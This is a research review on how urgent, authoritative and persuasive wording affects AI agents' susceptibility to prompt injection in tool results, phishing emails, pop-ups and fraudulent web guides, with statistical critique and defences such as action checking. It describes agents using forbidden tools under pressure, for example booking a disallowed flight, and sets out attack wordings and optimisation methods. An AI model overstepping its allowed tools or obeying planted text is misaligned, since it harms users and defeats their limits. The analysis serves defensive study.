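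In one case, a user urgently needed to be in Tokyo by 09:00. The agent searched for trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a forbidden flight "as an exception", citing the urgency. When the experimenters removed the urgent wording but kept the same impossible schedule, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route existed. This comparison comes close to isolating the effect of urgency, but it is an illustrative example, not a measured rate. The averages for high-pressure tasks don't separate the effect of urgent wording from that of the conflict between goal and rule.

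Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) built 979 scenarios for *PropensityBench* in which a safe tool always returns an error and a forbidden tool would complete the task. The agent then receives up to twelve messages of increasing pressure. One of the six kinds of pressure is time, with deadlines that shrink from more than six months to less than an hour. On average, agents used the forbidden tool in 18.6% of scenarios before any pressure and in 46.9% by the end. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 37.1% to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

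The averages combine all six kinds of pressure, although Sehwag and colleagues report that each kind had an effect. The senders also become more senior as the messages continue, from automated notifications to executives and board members, so urgency and authority rise together. The failure score can only rise as a run gets longer, because a scenario counts as a failure if the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point, and agents under pressure get up to 156 turns instead of 12. A fair comparison would give another group of agents the same number of turns and failed calls without the pressure. For some models, more than 90% of the forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages contributed.

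The name of the forbidden tool sometimes mattered more than the pressure. When the name sounded harmful, pressure raised the rate at which OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool from 7.8% to 15.8%. When the name sounded harmless, the rate under pressure was 59.3%, even though the warnings about the tool were the same.

Not all newer models respond to pressure in this way. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) compared agents in simulated economies when nobody asked them to break a rule and when another character pressed them to. Pressure raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's violation rate from 13.8% to 26.9%, but GPT-5.4's fell from 11.4% to 9.4% and GLM-5's from 10.1% to 7.8%. The comparison varies the source of the pressure and does not isolate the effect of deadlines. It also shows that a financial target alone can lead agents to break rules, so a test of urgency needs a baseline without urgent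 wording.

Threats may not make an agent work harder. *Trust Over Fear* (WUJI, 2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 nine debugging tasks, with and without a system prompt that threatened to replace it. Over five runs, the threats produced no significant improvement in the number of problems found or steps taken (all p > 0.3). A modest effect could easily go undetected in five runs, and the prompt did not set a deadline.

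### Why a user's urgency is different

A user is entitled to give the agent work and to say that it is urgent. The agent may then reasonably hurry, and it errs only if it does something harmful or skips a necessary check. Text in a log entry doesn't have the user's authority, so urgent wording there could also affect whether the agent treats a request as an instruction at all.

The success rate of an injection is *a* × *b*, where *a* is the probability that the agent treats the planted text as an instruction and *b* is the probability that it then carries out the request. For a user's request *a* is close to 1, so experiments like Kim's mainly measure *b*. Urgency might raise *b* from 5% to 15%, roughly as it did for Qwen3-32B, but also cut *a* from 60% to 20% by making the planted text look like a scam. The attack would then succeed 3% of the time with or without urgent wording. If urgency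 instead made the text sound more like the user, *a* and *b* would both rise, and the success rate would increase by more than the experiments on users' requests suggest.

The requests also differ. Kim and Meincke and colleagues used requests that a model should refuse from anybody, whereas many injected requests, such as forwarding a file, would be ordinary if they came from the user. For those, *b* may already be near 1, in which case urgency can make a difference only by changing *a*.

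Messages from another agent fall between a user's request and a log entry, because the recipient may have good reason to cooperate with the sender. In *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots (2026) asks separately who sent such a message, whether the evidence supports it, and whether the user has permitted the action it requests. A small model, Qwen3-4B, worked with another agent that asked for more than the user had allowed. When the other agent cited a limited earlier agreement as a reason to comply, the model's unauthorised requests rose from 43.3% to 96.7%. The agreement existed in both conditions, and the user's permissions did not change. A deadline could have a similar effect, since it also gives a reason to act without giving permission, but Boots tested appeals to authority and commitment, not urgency.

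## Experiments on urgent wording in tool results and emails

The two studies that most directly address urgency in text an agent retrieves seem to have conflicting results. In one, wording that combined urgency with authority appeared to make an agent more likely to follow planted instructions. In the other, the same combination made agents more likely to recognise a malicious email.

### One request in four wordings

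To compare wordings, Rashidi used GPT-4o-mini and the same 20 scenarios as in the test of position, four each on calendars, email, files, access permissions and deletion. The first tool result in each scenario also contained a request for a harmful action, such as sending the retrieved data to an outside address. The action and its target stayed the same across four wordings:

- Neutral wording added the action as a plain note.
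- Helpful wording presented it as a way to make the response complete.
- Persona wording told the agent that it was now in a mode for passing on data.
- The mixed wording posed as an official notice. Its template cancelled earlier instructions, cited compliance and demanded immediate action.

| Wording | Successful attacks (of 20) | Runs that reached the text | Success among those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
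| Neutral | 5 (25%) | 18 | 28% |
| Helpful | 11 (55%) | 19 | 58% |
| Authority and urgency | 12 (60%) | 18 | 67% |
| Persona | 15 (75%) | 19 | 79% |

Almost every run reached the planted text, so the differences come from how the model responded to it.

The experiment didn't test urgency separately from authority, and the wording that mixed them varied between scenarios. In one email scenario, the mixed wording consisted of a heading in capitals and an instruction to copy in another address, with no deadline. Helpful wording, which used neither pressure nor rank, succeeded only one fewer time than the mixed wording. These results suggest that GPT-4o-mini was more likely to comply when the text gave it some reason or role, but they don't show that urgency works better than a calm reason.

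### What twenty scenarios can show

With only 20 runs per wording, chance could explain much of the difference between 12 successes and 5. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 39–78% for the mixed wording and 11–47% for the neutral one.

Rashidi compared the two with Fisher's exact test. There were 17 successes in 40 runs. If wording made no difference, those 17 would be divided at random between the two groups of 20, and the probability that at least 12 would fall in the mixed group is

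P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(20, k) · C(20, 17 − k) / C(40, 17) ≈ 0.027, for k = 12 to 17,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Doubling this to allow for an equally large gap in the other direction gives p = 0.054, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. One more success with the mixed wording would have given p = 0.025, and one fewer p = 0.11. Rashidi had already found and corrected two false successes in the wording experiment, so changes of this size are realistic.

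Fisher's test also treats the two groups as unrelated, although both used the same 20 scenarios. The sign test that Kim used would suit the design better, but its result depends on how many scenarios succeeded only with neutral wording, which the published totals don't show. If none did, seven scenarios succeeded only with the mixed wording, and p = 2 × (1/2)⁷ = 0.016. If two did, p rises to 0.065.

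Rashidi estimated that 28 runs per wording would give an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 35 points. The same formula gives about 150 runs per wording for a 15-point gap, which was the observed difference between persona and mixed wording.

Rashidi concludes that none of the differences in wording is statistically significant, but tested each wording only against the mixed one. Fisher's test comparing persona wording (15 successes) with neutral wording (5 successes) gives p = 0.004, which stays below 0.05 even after a correction for all six possible comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that wording affects this model, but the clearest difference is between neutral wording and persona wording, which includes no claim of authority and no deadline.

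### Whether the agent reaches the text

Wording can affect an agent only if the agent reads it. For the test of position, which used only the mixed wording, Rashidi split the success rate at position *d* into two factors:

ASR(d) = P(agent reaches the text at d) × P(agent follows it, having reached it).

For the first three positions this gives 0.90 × 0.67 = 0.60, 0.35 × 0.57 = 0.20 and 0.35 × 0.29 = 0.10. The first factor accounts for most of the decline. Each scenario required only three tools, so an agent had to make extra calls to reach the fourth or fifth position. Only five of the 40 runs did, and no attack succeeded at those positions.

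The second factor also falls. Rashidi interprets this as growing resistance, because by the third result the agent has a settled understanding of its task and a stray command fits it less well. The data are too sparse to establish this. Comparing 12 of 18 runs at the first position with 2 of 7 at the third gives p = 0.18, and the runs that last longer come from a different mix of scenarios. Rashidi also inferred from the number of tool calls whether an agent had reached the injected text. In five combinations of scenario and position, a programming error kept the agent from receiving it.

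Another experiment varied the maximum number of turns. The paper gives the success rate under the shortest limit as 10% in one place and 60% in another, so this result can't support a conclusion.

Claude Haiku 4.5 followed none of the planted instructions at any position. At the first position, it made no tool calls in 9 of its 20 runs. For example, it answered a question about the week's meetings without opening the calendar. It used at least one tool in the other 11 runs. Rashidi suggests that Haiku's rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if it had to use its tools, but those 11 runs do not support this. They are also too few to rule out a true success rate as high as 28%. Haiku saw only the mixed wording, so the experiment does not show whether a calmer request would have done better.

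Rashidi noticed that the attacks tended to work when the harmful action resembled the user's task. GPT-4o-mini forwarded a financial report that it had been asked to find and summarise, but never added a hidden recipient to a thank-you email. Rashidi suggested that an attacker could exploit this by presenting the request as the next step in the user's work, but did not test that wording.

### Emails optimised against the agent

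*AgentPhishing* (Tan, Li and Zhao, 2026) tests an inbox assistant that receives one email, chooses an action and may draft a reply. The assistant counts as detecting a phishing email if it reports, archives or ignores the message, or unsubscribes. It counts as complying if it clicks a link, provides information or drafts an unsafe reply. Sending a harmless reply counts as neither.

A language model wrote the emails from a set of instructions, and a second model repeatedly revised those instructions using the agent's results. (AgentBait, a test of web agents, used fixed categories of attack instead.) A revision survived only if it raised the score

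J = 0.5(1 − D) + 0.3C + 0.2(1 − F₁),

where D is the detection rate, C is the compliance rate and F₁ measures how well the agent separates phishing from harmless email. Each revision also had to pass a realism check, in which the same model that made the revisions scored a sample of the resulting emails. The rules excluded explicit commands to override the agent's instructions.

All six agents in the main experiment detected every phishing email from public collections, but optimisation made phishing emails much more effective against some agents. After optimisation, Qwen3.7-Plus's detection rate fell from 92% to zero and its compliance rate rose from 8% to 83%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still detected every email optimised against them.

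Tan and colleagues then had a model label the emails for six principles of persuasion and compared the labels with the outcomes of 180 evaluations. The agents missed 51 of the emails and complied with 21. For each principle, the association with an outcome is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

For urgency and missed detection, *a* is the number of urgent emails the agents missed and *b* is the number they caught; *c* and *d* are the same counts for the other emails. A negative φ means the agents missed urgent emails less often than the others.

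Urgency was negatively associated with missed detection (φ = −0.20) and compliance (φ = −0.15). Authority was also negatively associated with missed detection (−0.15). Commitment and consistency, which covers requests framed as part of work the recipient has already started or agreed to, was positively associated with missed detection (0.24) and compliance (0.14). Friendliness was positively associated with missed detection (0.19) but had almost no association with compliance.

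If the 180 emails were independent, the association between urgency and missed detection would be unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.008), and the association with compliance would be borderline (p ≈ 0.05). However, the analysis pools emails written for six different agents. Sonnet 5 caught everything, so if its emails were more urgent than Qwen's, urgency would appear protective even if it had no effect on either model. Analyzing each agent separately would avoid this problem. Tan and colleagues describe the results as associations, not causal effects.

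The range of urgency was also narrow, because all six optimised sets of instructions told the writer to avoid it. This advice is weak evidence that urgency fails, since it also appears in the instructions for Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, where optimisation achieved almost nothing. The model that revised the instructions may have included it only because urgency is a common sign of phishing.

None of the harmless emails in the test combined urgency with a request, so the experiment cannot show whether agents that catch urgent phishing would also report a colleague's email about a real deadline as phishing.

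### Replacing ordinary work with urgency

A smaller experiment deliberately changed the wording. A model used the associations to write a "universal" set of instructions that framed each request as part of work in progress and prohibited urgency and authority. Emails written this way worked against four of nine additional agents, which detected fewer than 10% of them and complied with at least 45%. Tan and colleagues then tested two altered versions on two of the original agents. One removed the work-in-progress framing, and the other replaced it with authority and urgency.

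| Instructions for writing the emails | Gemini 3.5 Flash: detected | Gemini 3.5 Flash: complied | GPT-5.4: detected | GPT-5.4: complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work in progress | 67% | 8% | 25% | 17% |
| Work in progress removed | 92% | 8% | 58% | 0% |
| Authority and urgency instead | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Replacing the framing brought detection to 100% and compliance to zero, but part of that change came from removing the work-in-progress framing. The last two rows give the relevant comparison for authority and urgency. The percentages correspond to about 12 phishing emails per cell, so GPT-5.4's detections rose from 7 to 12 (p = 0.04) and Gemini's from 11 to 12. Compliance had little room to fall, since GPT-5.4's was already zero and Gemini's went from one email to none. The table is modest evidence that authority and urgency together help agents detect phishing, and almost no evidence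 about their effect on compliance. Neither this experiment nor Rashidi's tested urgency alone.

Urgency can also appear in emails about ordinary work. In one email that fooled Kimi K2.5, a supposed colleague discusses a data migration, asks for an access token in the middle of the message and mentions that the switch to the new system begins next Monday. The annotators marked this as both time pressure and commitment. A project deadline probably arouses less suspicion than an unexplained demand to act now. The attack prompt in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) also specifies short, casual emails that feel too routine to need checking.

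### Closer attempts to isolate urgency

Han and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of urgency from that of related cues. Their attacker can read an earlier, harmless conversation between the user and the agent, and cites a detail from it as a reason for the harmful action. The attacker's message stresses importance, urgency or both, or uses a low-key style for comparison. Across 74 matched AgentDojo cases, the urgent version succeeded 14.9 percentage points more often than the low-key one (95% interval 1.4 to 28.4). Stressing importance lowered the success rate by 1.4 points, and stressing both raised it by only 1.4. The small effect of combining them would be odd if urgency helped in general. Across 198 InjecAgent cases, each of the three emphatic styles added between 40 and 47 points.

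The low-key messages in those comparisons did not cite the conversation, so the gains reflect both the wording and the cited detail. Another set of results, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, avoids this problem because the low-key messages included the same detail. Its six groups total 272 cases, with success rates of 19% for the low-key style, 43% for urgency, 48% for importance and 46% for both. Urgent wording more than doubled the success rate, but stressing importance worked at least as well.

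The results also depended on the model and on how the detail was chosen. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, urgency reached 84% with one method of choosing the detail, compared with 42% for importance. With another method, both reached about 38%. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate a message's meaning from its layout and structure.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, show that results depend heavily on the wording chosen for comparison. They planted text in a document to make an assistant save a false fact about its user that could influence later conversations. They tested five wordings, 120 times each on every model.

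| Wording | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request to save | 95.8% | 97.5% | 24.2% |
| Urgency and authority | 94.2% | 97.5% | 14.2% |
| Conversational request to remember | 56.7% | 72.5% | 23.3% |
| Minimal note | 4.2% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Indirect remark | 3.3% | 8.3% | 0% |

Urgent and authoritative wording seems very powerful compared with the minimal note, but it added nothing over a clear request to use the memory tool, and on Haiku it did worse than that request. The difference on Haiku is less certain than 120 attempts would suggest, because Pulipaka and colleagues reused 30 document and goal pairs. Their urgent wording also included authority, and saving a fact is a much milder action than sending out a password. Even so, an apparent effect of urgency may arise because the neutral version was too weak to prompt any action.

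### Possible reasons for the disagreement

Different baselines could explain much of the conflict between Rashidi's results and those of Tan and colleagues. Rashidi compared authority and urgency with a bare instruction, while Tan and colleagues compared them with emails written to look like ordinary work. Pressure could be more persuasive than no reason but less persuasive than a good pretext, in which case both results would be right.

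Model generation is another possible explanation for the conflict, since GPT-4o-mini is about two years older than most of the agents that Tan and colleagues tested, and newer models have had more training against attacks. It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 saved the false fact in 97.5% of Pulipaka and colleagues' urgent attempts, yet detected every phishing email that used authority and urgency. Haiku 4.5, the only model tested both by Rashidi and by Tan and colleagues, doesn't clearly show the conflict either. It complied with about 6 of the 82 calm phishing emails (7%) and in none of the 11 runs in which it used its tools in Rashidi's experiment. With samples of that size, the underlying rate could be the same.

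The channel probably matters, because an inbox assistant's job is to judge each message and it can report one, whereas Rashidi's agent encountered the planted text while doing something else. The sender's standing may matter as well. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), the employee using a purchasing agent pressured it with tactics that included deadlines and claims of authority. This pressure led to large failures to follow an environmental rule across the twelve models tested.

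The comparison is also uneven because Tan and colleagues refined the work-in-progress emails over several rounds of feedback but did not optimise the version that substituted authority and urgency. An attacker who put the same effort into urgent emails might find some that work, perhaps by tying the deadline to a real project. Rashidi did not optimise any of the four wordings.

Running Rashidi's four wordings on GPT-5.4 and the urgent phishing emails on GPT-4o-mini would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of the channel. Both experiments would also need a version with a deadline but no claim of authority to isolate the effect of urgency.

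## Experiments on urgent wording in web pages and pop-ups

An agent that browses the web encounters urgent content designed for people, such as countdown timers, low-stock notices and pop-ups about a frozen account. Unlike an urgent email, a pop-up includes a button, and the agent often has to click something before it can continue its task. Several research teams have tested agents on pages like these, but most varied urgency together with other features.

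### How an agent reads a page

A browsing agent can receive a page as HTML, an accessibility tree, a screenshot, or a combination of these. The accessibility tree is a shorter outline, meant for screen readers, that lists each element with its role and label, such as a button labelled "Checkout". *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested all three forms, alone and in combination, and found very small differences in how often attacks succeeded.

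An agent chooses each step from the actions on the screen. A pop-up adds actions that serve a goal other than the user's, and it may cover the element the agent needs. The agent cannot ignore every pop-up, because it often has to deal with cookie notices and login boxes.

*Caution for the Environment* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often agents followed pop-ups that were irrelevant to the task but not malicious, such as advertisements and notifications in a simulated shop. The right action was to close the pop-up. GPT-4o followed it in 6.5% of cases when working from a screenshot alone, and in 26.0% when also given a text list of the available actions. The rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 11.9% to 21.7%. Perhaps a plain list presents the pop-up's buttons as equal to the page's own. Newer models may behave differently.

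Website owners use urgent wording too. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) concerns dark patterns, which are interface designs that trick users into doing something that benefits the site, such as granting a permission they would otherwise refuse. Researchers disagree about which of these designs count as urgency. *DECEPTICON* (2025) puts countdown timers and limited-availability messages in one category because they work in similar ways. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) separates them, with a timer on one product page and a notice that two items remain on another. Separating them is useful because low stock also suggests that other people liked the product, whereas a timer only gives a reason to hurry.

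### Five kinds of lure

In *When Bots Take the Bait*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) compared urgency with four other lures in an attack they call AgentBait. They tested five frameworks (programs that connect a language model to a browser), all running GPT-4o. Each of the 500 tasks put a lure and a harmful request on a page for shopping, job applications, travel, surveys or email. The harmful step could be granting a permission, downloading a file, or giving away personal or financial details. An attack counted as successful if the agent's action log contained that step.

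The urgency category covered countdowns, limited quotas and claims such as an account being frozen. The other lures were a forged trusted identity, a claim that most users had complied, a reward, and a request presented as the next step of the task.

| Framework | Urgency | Others complied | Reward | Trusted identity | Fake workflow step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use | 83% | 60% | 54% | 81% | 73% |
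| LiteWebAgent | 74% | 73% | 75% | 75% | 79% |
| Agent-E | 58% | 65% | 73% | 85% | 76% |
| SeeAct | 55% | 65% | 69% | 68% | 75% |
| Skyvern-AI | 43% | 63% | 78% | 70% | 77% |
| Average | 62.6% | 65.2% | 69.8% | 75.8% | 76.0% |

Urgency had the lowest average success rate, but it was the most successful lure against Browser Use and the least successful against three other frameworks. Every framework ran GPT-4o, so the 40-point range across frameworks must come from what the frameworks add, such as their own instructions and their ways of reading and operating a page. Each framework ran 100 tasks with each lure, so a gap of less than about 13 points within a row could be chance.

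What an attack asked for affected its success more than whether its lure was urgency or a fake workflow step. Attacks that sought a permission succeeded 80.9% of the time, compared with 56.4% for those that sought sensitive data. Success also depended on how well the harmful step fitted the user's goal. Attacks succeeded 53–55% of the time when the step contradicted the goal, for instance because the user had forbidden it, and 72–75% of the time when the step seemed compatible.

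Wu and colleagues also varied whether the user's instructions contained a fact that contradicted the lure, such as that an account was in good standing when the page claimed it was frozen. Including such a fact lowered the lure's success by only two or three points, so the agents apparently made little use of evidence that a claim was false. However, the paper does not report this result separately for urgency.

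Pop-ups seemed to work better when they opened with the page. These succeeded in 54.4% of cases, compared with 36.0% for pop-ups that appeared after the agent had clicked something. Most of the difference came from the Skyvern-AI framework, where the rate fell from 72% to 8%. Without Skyvern-AI, the averages are 50% and 43%.

### A baseline without the lure

Some agents would have filled in the field or clicked the button without any lure, so the 62.6% figure overstates the effect of urgency. Wu and colleagues compared the same request with and without a lure in only one test, in which agents filled out a course registration form with a harmful request at the end. With no added wording, the attack succeeded in 55.0% of cases. Adding a sentence that presented the request as part of registration raised this by 23 points to 78.4%, so the attack was about 70% as successful without the lure as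 with it.

The percentages are consistent with 12 runs for each framework and wording, which would mean 33 successes out of 60 without the sentence and 47 out of 60 with it (p ≈ 0.01). The success rate was 48.4% when the sentence named a different course and 65.0% when it called the steps optional. With samples of that size, neither rate differs reliably from the 55.0% without the sentence.

The main experiment did not test the urgent pages without their lure. Urgency added about eight points if those pages would have succeeded 55% of the time without it, but weakened the attacks if they would have succeeded 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues did test the effect of authority by removing words such as "official" and "government", which cut the success of the trusted-identity attacks by 14.3% on average. They did not do the same for urgency, and their follow-up on copies of 26 real websites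 used only fake workflow steps and trusted identities. AgentBait therefore ranks urgency against other lures but does not isolate its effect.

### Changing a pop-up's look or its text

In *EVA*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of a pop-up's appearance and its wording on AI agents. The agents worked from screenshots of copied Amazon, Gmail, Discord and YouTube pages, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked the pop-up's target button. In a pilot with 100 tasks, they kept the text fixed and varied the pop-up's size, position and text colour. Success rates ranged from 13.3% to 19.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 28.3% to 40.0% for GPT-4V. Rewriting the text had a much larger effect. On the full set of 252 tasks, it raised success rates from 16.2% to 68.4% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 23.6% to 61.4% for GPT-4V.

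A language model rewrote each failed pop-up according to how it had failed. If the agent had closed the pop-up, the model made the text look more like a trustworthy system notice. If the agent had ignored it, the model made the text more urgent. Producing a successful pop-up took fewer than two rounds on average. Lu and colleagues then condensed the successful texts into general rules. The final success rates are for pop-ups that a model wrote from these rules for new pages, without knowing the user's task. Pop-ups that a model wrote without the rules succeeded 38.8% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 44.4% against GPT-4V, so about half of the improvement did not require the rules.

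Lu and colleagues searched for effective texts but tried only a fixed set of designs, so their comparison of text and appearance is uneven. *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) searched for effective appearances instead. They placed harmless icons, with no persuasive message, where an agent might mistake them for the element it needed. Across 19 models, an icon that had once caused a wrong click attracted the agent in more than 15% of later attempts, while randomly placed icons did so in less than 1%. Appearance can therefore redirect an agent by confusing it about where to click. Lu and colleagues showed only that once a pop-up is legible, its size, position and colour make little difference to whether the agent obeys it.

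### What "urgency" means in EVA

Lu and colleagues first ran an exploratory study with five styles of persuasion. Of the successful texts, 56.6% relied on trust and 40.0% on urgency. They cite the combined 96.6% as their reason for concentrating on those two styles. Without the number of failures in each style, these percentages don't show that urgent texts succeeded more often than others.

The counts from the main search have a different problem, which is that the program chose its strategy according to how the agent had resisted. It succeeded 126 times through trust and 3 times through urgency against UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and 37 and 117 times against GUI-Owl-7B. The difference may mean only that one model tends to close pop-ups and the other tends to ignore them.

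Lu and colleagues define urgency as a false prerequisite, a made-up step that the agent must supposedly complete before it can continue. A text can invent such a step without mentioning a deadline, but the rewriting instructions also asked for time pressure or consequences, and the resulting rules include countdowns and threats of lost data. The rules also recommend posing as the system. EVA is good evidence that agents obey pop-ups that seem to block their work, as the obstacle explanation predicts, but it does not isolate the effect of a deadline.

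### A claimed alignment paradox

Lu and colleagues also propose an "alignment paradox". They argue that alignment training, which teaches a model to follow legitimate instructions and refuse harmful ones, also makes the model defer to pop-ups that look official.

Their success rates don't support this. They describe GPT-4V as having extensive alignment training, but the attack succeeded less often against it (61.4%) than against Qwen2.5-VL-7B (68.4%) or Qwen3-VL-8B (84.7%). It succeeded about 59% of the time against two models built for operating screens. On the Gmail pages, pop-ups produced with the rules fooled GPT-4V 18.5% of the time, less than the 26.4% for the original text.

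The argument is instead based on how quickly the search succeeded. GPT-4V and Qwen3-VL-8B each needed an average of 1.18 rounds, compared with 1.71 for GUI-Owl-7B. But nobody measured how much alignment training each model had received, and the models also differ in size, training data and ability to read a screen. A fair test would be to attack the same model before and after alignment training. Korgul and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since GPT-5 was the most resistant of their six models, but that comparison has the same weakness.

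### Scarcity, buttons and tailored wording

Korgul and colleagues' benchmark, TRAP, puts persuasive text and a button or link into parts of a page that ordinary users can edit, such as a product review or the location of a calendar event. An attack succeeds when the agent clicks it. The researchers paired 18 ordinary tasks with 35 texts, which combined seven principles of persuasion with five technical tricks, such as a fake chain of reasoning. Attacks succeeded in 948 of 3,780 runs on six models (25%), with rates from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1.

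Scarcity, which includes the fear of missing out, is the principle closest to urgency. It accounts for 13.7% of the successful attacks. Because each of the seven principles appeared in 540 of the 3,780 runs, this share works out to 130 successes for scarcity, a success rate of 24%. Authority had the same rate. Appeals to what other people do succeeded in 32% of runs, and appeals to a shared identity in 18%.

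Scarcity was therefore about average. TRAP cannot show whether scarcity helped, because every text used some principle of persuasion, leaving no neutral text for comparison. It also does not isolate time pressure, since an offer can be scarce without a deadline.

Whether the text came with a button or a link made a much larger difference. On one email task, Korgul and colleagues tested 35 texts with each. The button versions succeeded 46% of the time against GPT-OSS-120B and the link versions 6%. The rates were 66% and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 46% and 6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These agents read the accessibility tree, which gives a control's role, such as button or link, but not its colour or shape. An urgent notice with a button could easily succeed more often than a calm one with a link, even if the urgency had no effect.

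Attacks also succeeded more often when the text mentioned the user's task. In one calendar task, Korgul and colleagues changed no more than a fifth of the text, for example by referring to the event's details instead of unspecified content, and successes rose from 7 to 39 out of 210. In a food-delivery task, successes rose from 14 to 35. The researchers caution against generalising from two tasks, but the result agrees with Wu and colleagues' course-registration test, where a sentence worked only if it named the right course.

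### Nudges with a known baseline

*A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem of the missing baseline with a shopping experiment. It tests nudges, which are small changes in how a page presents options that leave every option open. Each of 3,600 agents, running on six recent models, bought six groceries and chose between two products each time. Some agents found one product already selected, and others saw one marked as having the highest customer satisfaction. Halimeh and colleagues switched which product received the nudge so that any natural preference for a product would cancel out. Agents without a nudge should therefore have picked the target product half the time, and they did.

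| Condition | Chose the target, no reasoning | Chose the target, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No nudge | about 50% | about 50% |
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Marked as highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Both nudges had large effects. Reasoning weakened the effect of preselecting a product and slightly strengthened the effect of the satisfaction mark, but these changes varied across models. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, reasoning cut acceptance of the preselected product from 84% to 48%, which eliminated the effect of preselection.

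Following the nudge did no obvious harm here, because the user had expressed no preference and high customer satisfaction is a sensible reason to choose one brand of pasta over another. The experiment did not include urgency, and Halimeh and colleagues name scarcity cues as an open question.

Scarcity cues might act automatically, like a preselected product. If so, more reasoning should weaken their effect. But a timer also gives the agent a claim to think about, as the satisfaction mark does, so more reasoning might instead strengthen its effect. Putting a timer on one of the two products in the same shop would test this and would separate the effect of urgency from the effects of the user's goal, the sender's authority and the type of button.

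### Removing the deadline from a longer fraud

*The Long Con on the Web* comes closest to isolating the effect of a deadline. A coding agent looks up how to do an office task and finds a fraudulent guide. The site gives five pieces of correct advice that the agent can check, then presents an unauthorised action, such as signing a document or deleting data, as the next step. The researchers built 56 simulated workplaces and counted an attack as successful only if the server recorded the harmful change. The attack success rate reached 85.7% for Codex with GPT-5.5, 67.9% for ZCode with GLM-5.3-Flash and 60.7% for QwenCode with Qwen3.7-Plus.

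Each workplace allowed up to two attempts and counted as a success if either one worked, so these figures are not directly comparable with the single-attempt rates in TRAP. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a rate of 85.7% would correspond to about 62% per attempt.

The researchers then removed one element of the final page at a time.

| Version of the page | ZCode | Codex |
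|---|---|---|
| Complete | 67.9% | 85.7% |
| Without the deadline | 48.0% | 21.0% |
| Without the threatened loss | 43.0% | 18.0% |
| Without the cited policy | 41.0% | 12.5% |
| Without the promised shortcut | 54.0% | 27.0% |
| Without official branding | 43.0% | 29.0% |

Removing only the deadline reduced successes on Codex from 48 workplaces to about 12, a far larger drop than chance could explain. On ZCode, successes fell from 38 to about 27, a drop of borderline statistical significance (p ≈ 0.05).

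However, removing any of the other elements lowered the success rate by a similar amount. On Codex, the five drops add up to 321 percentage points, although the full page's success rate was only 85.7%. The elements evidently depend on one another, so no share of the success can be attributed to the deadline alone. The experiment also did not test a page with an unimportant sentence removed, which would have shown how much of the drop came from disturbing a carefully built page. The page without a deadline still threatened a loss, so some urgency remained.

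The researchers also did not add a deadline to an otherwise plain request. Their results show that a deadline can be an important part of an elaborate fraud, but they do not show whether a deadline makes a simple injection more effective.

The earlier help mattered as much as any element of the page. Without it, the complete page, including the deadline, succeeded in 25.0% of workplaces on Codex and 37.5% on ZCode. This may help explain why combining urgency with authority made phishing emails easier to detect in Tan and colleagues' experiment. The senders of those emails had given no earlier help, whereas this deadline concerned the current task and came from a source that had been right five times.

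Attacks on ZCode succeeded 67.9% of the time with GLM-5.3-Flash, compared with 25.0% with the older GLM-5.1. The researchers think the newer model carries out instructions more readily and checks less.

They also used guides with only harmless advice to test whether an agent would find such a site on the real web. ZCode found the guide through a Bing search in 46 of 56 tasks and used it in 43.

### Checking the action instead of the wording

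The studies of AgentBait and the long fraud each propose a defence, and neither defence tries to recognise urgent or deceptive language. Wu and colleagues' program, SUPERVISOR, uses a language model to examine each action before the browser carries it out. It checks the page against facts in the user's instructions, such as whether a reply is going to the address the user gave. It also works out from the user's request which kinds of action and personal information the task allows, and blocks anything else.

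SUPERVISOR reduced attack success by an average of 78.1% relative to no defence, which implies a fall from 67.5% to about 15%. It increased running time by 7.7% and lowered the completion rate on 500 ordinary web tasks from 81.7% to 79.0%. AGrail, an existing defence that also checks actions, reduced attack success by 63.9% and lowered the completion rate to 72.4%. Adding safety warnings to the agent's prompt left the completion rate almost unchanged at 81.4% but gave the weakest protection.

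The test favoured SUPERVISOR in one respect, because Wu and colleagues defined their attacks by a conflict with the user's stated facts or goal, which is exactly what SUPERVISOR checks for. Few real users will mention in advance that an employer never asks for an ID number. When a request was as vague as "complete the form", SUPERVISOR sometimes let the agent hand over private information. Wu and colleagues leave open how it would perform against adaptive attacks. Because the checking model also reads the page, an attacker could try to manipulate it too.

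The defence in *The Long Con on the Web*, called action-authorization separation, is a set of rules in the system prompt. For a sensitive action *a*, the agent must apply

Allow(a) = SrcOK(a) ∧ Nec(a) ∧ Auth(a).

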